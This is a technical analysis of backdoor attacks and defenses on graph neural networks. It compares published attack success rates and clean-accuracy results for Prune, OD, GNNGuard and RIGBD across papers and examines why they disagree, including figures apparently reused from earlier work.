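Similarity filters should do the most harm on heterophilous graphs, where honest links tend to join dissimilar nodes. In a marketplace graph that links buyers to sellers, for example, the two groups have very different profiles, so a similarity filter would start by cutting the links between them. If a fraudulent seller closely copied an honest seller's profile, the model might need those links to recognize the fraud from the buyers the account deals with.

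The filter is also less useful on such a graph. Clean edges already have low similarity, so a trigger edge can connect dissimilar nodes without standing out. The defender would lose more of the evidence used to classify clean nodes and remove fewer of the triggers.

Flickr offers only weak evidence for this, even though its linked images often have different labels and pruning lowers its clean accuracy by two to three points. Linked nodes can have different labels and still have similar features. Pan and colleagues found that clean nodes resembled their neighborhoods more on Flickr than on Cora or Pubmed. (Comparisons between graphs are rough, because their features record different things.) By this measure, Flickr isn't a graph of dissimilar neighbors, so a filter that compares features has no particular tendency to cut the edges between its classes.

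Zhang and colleagues tested RIGBD against the DPGBA attack with 20 poisoned nodes on three more graphs where linked nodes usually have different labels. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

| Graph | No defense | RIGBD |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Cornell | 50.0 | 53.5 |
| Texas | 44.4 | 42.9 |

Wisconsin has only 251 nodes, and Cornell and Texas have 183 each. A tenth of the nodes serve as the clean test set, or about 18 per run for Cornell and Texas. Over five runs, the difference comes to about three predictions on Cornell and one or two on Texas. The attack is also unrealistically heavy, with about one poisoned node for every seven real nodes in the Cornell and Texas training graphs.

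The results therefore give little indication of how much RIGBD reduces clean accuracy on heterophilous graphs, and even less of how much edge removal does. Zhang and colleagues compared RIGBD, which deletes no edges, only with an undefended GCN. Running Prune and GNNGuard on a large heterophilous graph would be a much better test.

RIGBD's errors on Texas suggest one way purification could reduce clean accuracy. Its 70 percent precision there means it flagged about seven clean nodes, nearly one in twenty of the real nodes in the training graph. On a larger graph with the same error rate, the retraining step would suppress many correct labels.

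### Which nodes lose accuracy

The main comparisons in all three defense tests above report one accuracy figure for the whole clean test set. A small drop in that figure could mean a slight loss everywhere or a severe loss for a few nodes.

Pruning can harm accuracy most at nodes with few links. Suppose the features of a node's neighbors vary independently around the average for their class, with variance $\sigma^2$. The average over $d$ neighbors then has variance $\sigma^2/d$. Losing one of two neighbors doubles this variance, while losing two of twenty raises it by only 11 percent. If a node loses its only neighbor, the model can classify it only from its own features.

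If Prune deleted 10% of links at random, a node with one link would have a one in ten chance of losing it, while a node with four would have a one in ten thousand chance of losing them all. New users on a social network usually have few links, so they could account for much of the accuracy loss even if average accuracy barely changed.

Zhang and colleagues compared nodes by number of neighbors, but they measured RIGBD's suspicion scores rather than accuracy. Clean nodes with few neighbors scored far below poisoned ones on Cora, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv, so RIGBD is unlikely to flag clean nodes on these graphs just because they have few links. We can't assume the same of Prune or GNNGuard, which act on every dissimilar edge.

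Outlier filters put small classes at risk. An autoencoder learns to rebuild common patterns best, so members of a rare class may have large reconstruction errors because the model has seen few nodes like them. OGB-arxiv has 40 classes, so an average class contains 2.5 percent of the nodes, and a filter that removes 3 percent could delete an entire class of that size. Losing a class that makes up 0.5 percent of the graph would lower overall accuracy by at most half a point, which is less than the variation between some papers' results for the same model.

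In fraud detection, the smaller class usually matters more. Suppose 2 percent of accounts are fraudulent, and a model correctly classifies 99 percent of honest accounts and 80 percent of fraudulent ones. Its overall accuracy is 98.6 percent. If cleaning the graph reduces the share of fraudulent accounts the model catches to 40 percent, overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 points, to 97.8, but the average of the two class accuracies falls by 20 points, from 89.5 to 69.5.

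## Why published results for the same defense disagree

Zhang et al. (2025), who proposed RIGBD, and Pan et al. (2026), who proposed CoGBD, tested many of the same defenses against the same attacks, and their stated setups are nearly identical. Both poisoned 40 nodes on Cora, 160 each on Pubmed and Flickr, and 565 on OGB-arxiv, used three-node triggers, and averaged five runs of a two-layer GCN. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with Zhang et al.'s figure before the slash and Pan et al.'s after it.

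| Defense, attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, GTA | 98.98 / 99.78 | 93.09 / 97.40 | 88.45 / 100.00 | 75.34 / 92.72 |
| None, UGBA | 98.76 / 99.63 | 96.42 / 99.52 | 93.14 / 98.83 | 98.82 / 99.14 |
| None, DPGBA | 97.72 / 96.61 | 98.63 / 99.03 | 90.79 / 99.98 | 95.63 / 96.75 |
| Prune, GTA | 17.63 / 20.59 | 28.10 / 21.88 | 12.56 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.09 |
| Prune, UGBA | 98.89 / 97.34 | 92.87 / 100.00 | 91.43 / 98.95 | 93.07 / 92.73 |
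| Prune, DPGBA | 91.82 / 20.81 | 88.64 / 40.71 | 88.96 / 91.67 | 90.47 / 0.16 |
| OD, GTA | 0.04 / 59.56 | 0.03 / 40.00 | 2.12 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
| OD, UGBA | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 23.45 | 1.65 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.04 |
| OD, DPGBA | 94.33 / 94.10 | 91.32 / 99.59 | 90.42 / 99.29 | 93.30 / 96.86 |
| GNNGuard, GTA | 40.22 / 38.97 | 26.93 / 27.22 | 0.00 / 3.60 | 0.04 / 1.05 |
| GNNGuard, UGBA | 43.17 / 28.41 | 98.97 / 19.95 | 96.93 / 0.00 | 95.21 / 78.65 |
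| GNNGuard, DPGBA | 85.61 / 89.37 | 44.12 / 96.08 | 95.85 / 92.85 | 94.66 / 96.79 |
| RIGBD, GTA | 0.00 / 9.74 | 0.01 / 2.30 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
| RIGBD, UGBA | 0.01 / 13.21 | 0.01 / 11.76 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
| RIGBD, DPGBA | 0.01 / 12.40 | 0.03 / 1.61 | 0.00 / 9.81 | 0.00 / 0.02 |

Both papers also tested randomized smoothing, ABL and RobustGCN (a GCN that represents each node as a probability distribution). That makes 84 defended results in common. The two papers agree to within 5 points on 35 of them and differ by more than 20 points on 18, six of which are for ABL.

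Small gaps between papers need no special explanation, because each paper also reports different results for the same attack on the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues report both 97.72 and 93.48 percent for DPGBA without a defense on Cora, with 40 poisoned nodes. Pan and colleagues report 92.72, 99.96 and 100.0 percent in three tests of GTA without a defense on OGB-arxiv, all with 565 poisoned nodes and three-node triggers.

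### Figures from earlier papers

Some of the 2025 results for Prune are probably not new measurements. The table compares them with the 2023 results of Dai and colleagues, who introduced Prune and UGBA.

| Attack, graph | ASR, 2023 | ASR, 2025 | Clean accuracy, 2023 | Clean accuracy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, Cora | 17.63 | 17.63 | 83.06 | 83.06 |
| GTA, Pubmed | 28.10 | 28.10 | 85.05 | 85.05 |
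| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 0.01 | 0.01 | 63.97 | 63.97 |
| UGBA, Cora | 98.89 | 98.89 | 82.66 | 82.66 |
| UGBA, Pubmed | 92.87 | 92.87 | 85.09 | 85.09 |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 93.07 | 93.07 | 62.58 | 62.58 |
| GTA, Flickr | 0.00 | 12.56 | 42.71 | 41.27 |
| UGBA, Flickr | 90.34 | 91.43 | 42.99 | 43.65 |

All twelve numbers for Cora, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv match those of Dai and colleagues to two decimals, even though Dai and colleagues poisoned far fewer nodes and averaged over three architectures. Their results for GCN alone differ, for example 94.0 percent for UGBA on OGB-arxiv. The 98.89 percent for UGBA on Cora also conflicts with their detailed results, which list 99.6 percent for every architecture. A new experiment would be unlikely to reproduce that discrepancy.

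Zhang and colleagues almost certainly copied these figures, so the figures don't count as a replication. They were also measured against a weaker attack than the one the other defenses in the 2025 comparison faced.

The undefended GTA and UGBA results may have a similar problem. On the same three graphs, all six 2025 results are within 0.3 points of the 2023 results for GCN, even though the stated number of poisoned nodes is larger. The clearest example is GTA on OGB-arxiv, which reached 75.2 percent with 160 poisoned nodes in 2023 and 75.34 percent with a stated 565 in 2025, whereas Pan and colleagues measured 92.72 percent with 565. The 2025 runs may have used the smaller numbers, but that is only a guess because the results are close, not identical.

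Copied figures are also the best explanation for the largest gap in the comparison, which is for Prune against DPGBA. The 2025 figures for Cora, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv match those in the paper that introduced DPGBA. That paper tested Prune against a version of DPGBA with UGBA's similarity loss added, but Zhang and colleagues list the results simply as DPGBA.

Pan and colleagues, by contrast, say DPGBA has no similarity constraint. On OGB-arxiv, their DPGBA trigger nodes had an average similarity of 0.09 to their neighborhoods, compared with 0.83 for clean nodes, so Prune should catch them easily. The two papers therefore probably tested different attacks under the same name, and Prune stopped the standard one on OGB-arxiv but not the one adapted to evade it.

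The size of the gap on each graph supports this. The two papers' results differ by 48 to 90 points on the three graphs with copied figures, but by less than 3 points on Flickr, where the 2025 figure appears to be new.

In tests on Flickr by Pan and colleagues, Prune stopped GTA completely but left DPGBA with a 91.67 percent success rate, even though the two attacks' trigger nodes are equally dissimilar to their neighborhoods. The DPGBA runs may have targeted Flickr's largest class, which a weak model predicts for many nodes even without a trigger. The same suspicion applies to SimGuard's results on Flickr.

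The 2026 paper may not be fully independent of the 2025 one either. Both report the same clean accuracies for an undefended GAT on Pubmed under the three attacks (82.60, 83.05 and 83.56 percent), although the corresponding attack success rates differ by one or two points. This doesn't affect the GCN results compared above.

### Settings that the papers leave out

| Setting | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
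| Prune's cut-off | About 0.1 to 0.8, by graph | Tuned on validation nodes, no values | Not given |
| UGBA's similarity threshold | 0.5, or 0.8 on OGB-arxiv | Tuned on validation nodes, no values | Default of the released code |
| Target class | 0 | Not given | Not given |
| Whether Prune also filters the test graph | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Spread between runs | Given | Not given | Not given |

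Dai et al. and Zhang et al. link to public code, which could fill some of these gaps, but Pan et al. do not. Even public code may not be conclusive, because its current defaults may differ from the settings used to produce a published table.

The missing cut-offs matter because tuning on validation nodes favors light pruning, which lets more triggers through. But a different cut-off is unlikely to explain the DPGBA result on OGB-arxiv, because almost any reasonable cut-off for that graph would separate an average similarity of 0.09 from one of 0.83.

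Cleaning the test graph could matter even more than cleaning the training graph, because some triggers make even a clean model misclassify. Two groups could run the same filter on the same training graph and report very different success rates because only one also filtered the test nodes.

The victim model's architecture can change results a lot. In 2023, with no defense, the GTA attack on OGB-arxiv succeeded 55.5 percent of the time against GraphSage and 94.3 percent against GAT. Architecture can't explain the gaps between the 2025 and 2026 papers if both used a GCN as stated.

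### OD, the number of triggers and random seeds

OD's results against GTA may depend on how many nodes the attacker poisons. In its original form, OD removes 3 percent of the nodes. With 40 triggers added, Cora's training graph has about 2,290 nodes, so OD removes about 69. The triggers contain 120 nodes, so at least 51 trigger nodes remain. The paper that introduced OD poisoned only 10 nodes on Cora, which added 30 trigger nodes, few enough for OD to remove them all.

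On Pubmed, the quota of about 488 is barely larger than the 480 trigger nodes. On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, it is more than twice as large as needed. In Pan and colleagues' results, GTA's success rate falls in the same order, from 59.56 percent on Cora to 40.00 percent on Pubmed and zero on Flickr and OGB-arxiv.

This explanation assumes that they kept the 3 percent quota, which they don't confirm. It also fits poorly with their result for UGBA on Cora, where OD stopped the attack completely despite the same number of trigger nodes. Removing the one node that attaches each trigger would be enough to stop the attack, so OD may have ranked these 40 attaching nodes highest for UGBA but not for GTA.

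The defense may also work in some runs and fail in others. Three runs at 99.3 percent and two at zero would give the average of 59.56 percent, and two runs at 100 and three at zero would give the 40.00 on Pubmed. Pan and colleagues also report exactly 20.00 percent for SPEAR against ABL on Flickr, which one run at 100 and four at zero could produce. Without the individual runs, we can't tell whether a defense is moderately effective in every run or fails completely in some.

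Random seeds are a poor explanation for the gaps of 90 points or more. Suppose each run succeeds completely with probability $p$ and otherwise fails. The chance that all five runs succeed in one paper and all five fail in the other is

$$p^5(1-p)^5 \le \left(\tfrac14\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{1024}.$$

### GNNGuard and how the attacker tunes UGBA

On Flickr, UGBA's success rate against GNNGuard was 96.93 percent in one paper and 0 percent in the other. The two papers' results for GTA against GNNGuard, however, are within four percentage points of each other on every graph. The two versions of GNNGuard therefore probably behave alike, and the disagreement more likely comes from UGBA's triggers.

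UGBA can evade a similarity check only if its training enforces the similarity constraint. Pan and colleagues tried several learning rates and network sizes for the attacks but don't say how they chose among them. If they picked the settings with the highest success rate against an undefended model, that choice would not have favored triggers that resemble their targets. Their UGBA triggers still evaded Prune on Flickr, so either the constraint had some effect or Prune's cut-off was low.

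This is conjecture, and it doesn't cover DPGBA on Pubmed, where GNNGuard did much *worse* in the 2026 paper.

### When a higher success rate may be the better result

RIGBD's results on Cora look worse in the 2026 paper, with attack success rates of 9.74 to 13.21 percent instead of nearly zero. But if the test includes nodes that already belong to the target class, then on a graph with seven equally common classes, even a model with no backdoor could have a success rate of up to about 14 percent.

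The 13.21 percent could therefore mean that RIGBD removed the backdoor and still classified nodes from the target class correctly. The 0.01 percent could mean that retraining made the model avoid the target class even for nodes that belong to it. Stopping retraining at different points could explain the whole gap. Neither paper says whether its test excludes nodes from the target class.

The same reasoning might apply to OD against UGBA on Pubmed, where the 2026 figure of 23.45 percent is close to that graph's apparent floor of 22 percent. But Pan and colleagues report zero for the same defense and attack on Cora, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation because Cora should have a floor too.

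### Who has repeated these experiments

Enyan Dai, Minhua Lin and Suhang Wang co-wrote all three papers that introduced UGBA, DPGBA and RIGBD. Those papers also introduced Prune and OD. Reusing code and results within a group is normal, but agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups.

Other groups have tested RIGBD, usually in papers promoting their own methods. Pan and colleagues and *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* each proposed a rival defense, and the SPEAR paper proposed an attack, so these groups had less reason to tune RIGBD carefully than its developers did. The published success rates for UGBA against RIGBD on Cora are 0.01, 13.21 and more than 92 percent. Target-class nodes might explain the second figure but not the third.

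A neutral benchmark would help, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues cite one for graph backdoor defenses.

### What a fair comparison would report

A reader could interpret these results much more easily if each paper gave:

- the cut-off or quota for every filter, and the share of clean and trigger edges it removed;
- whether the filter also ran on the test graph;
- the target class, and whether the ASR excludes nodes that already belong to it;
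- the share of test nodes that a clean model assigns to the target class, both with and without triggers;
- the attack's settings, including any similarity constraint, and how the experimenters chose them;
- the result of every run;
- which figures come from earlier papers, and the setup behind them.

Publishing the poisoned graphs and the triggered test graphs would help most in explaining the disagreement. Dai and colleagues released the list of nodes they poisoned, but the triggers can differ between training runs. With shared graphs, anyone could run both groups' versions of Prune on both groups' DPGBA triggers. Comparing the success rates would show whether the disagreement comes from the attack's triggers or from the version of Prune.
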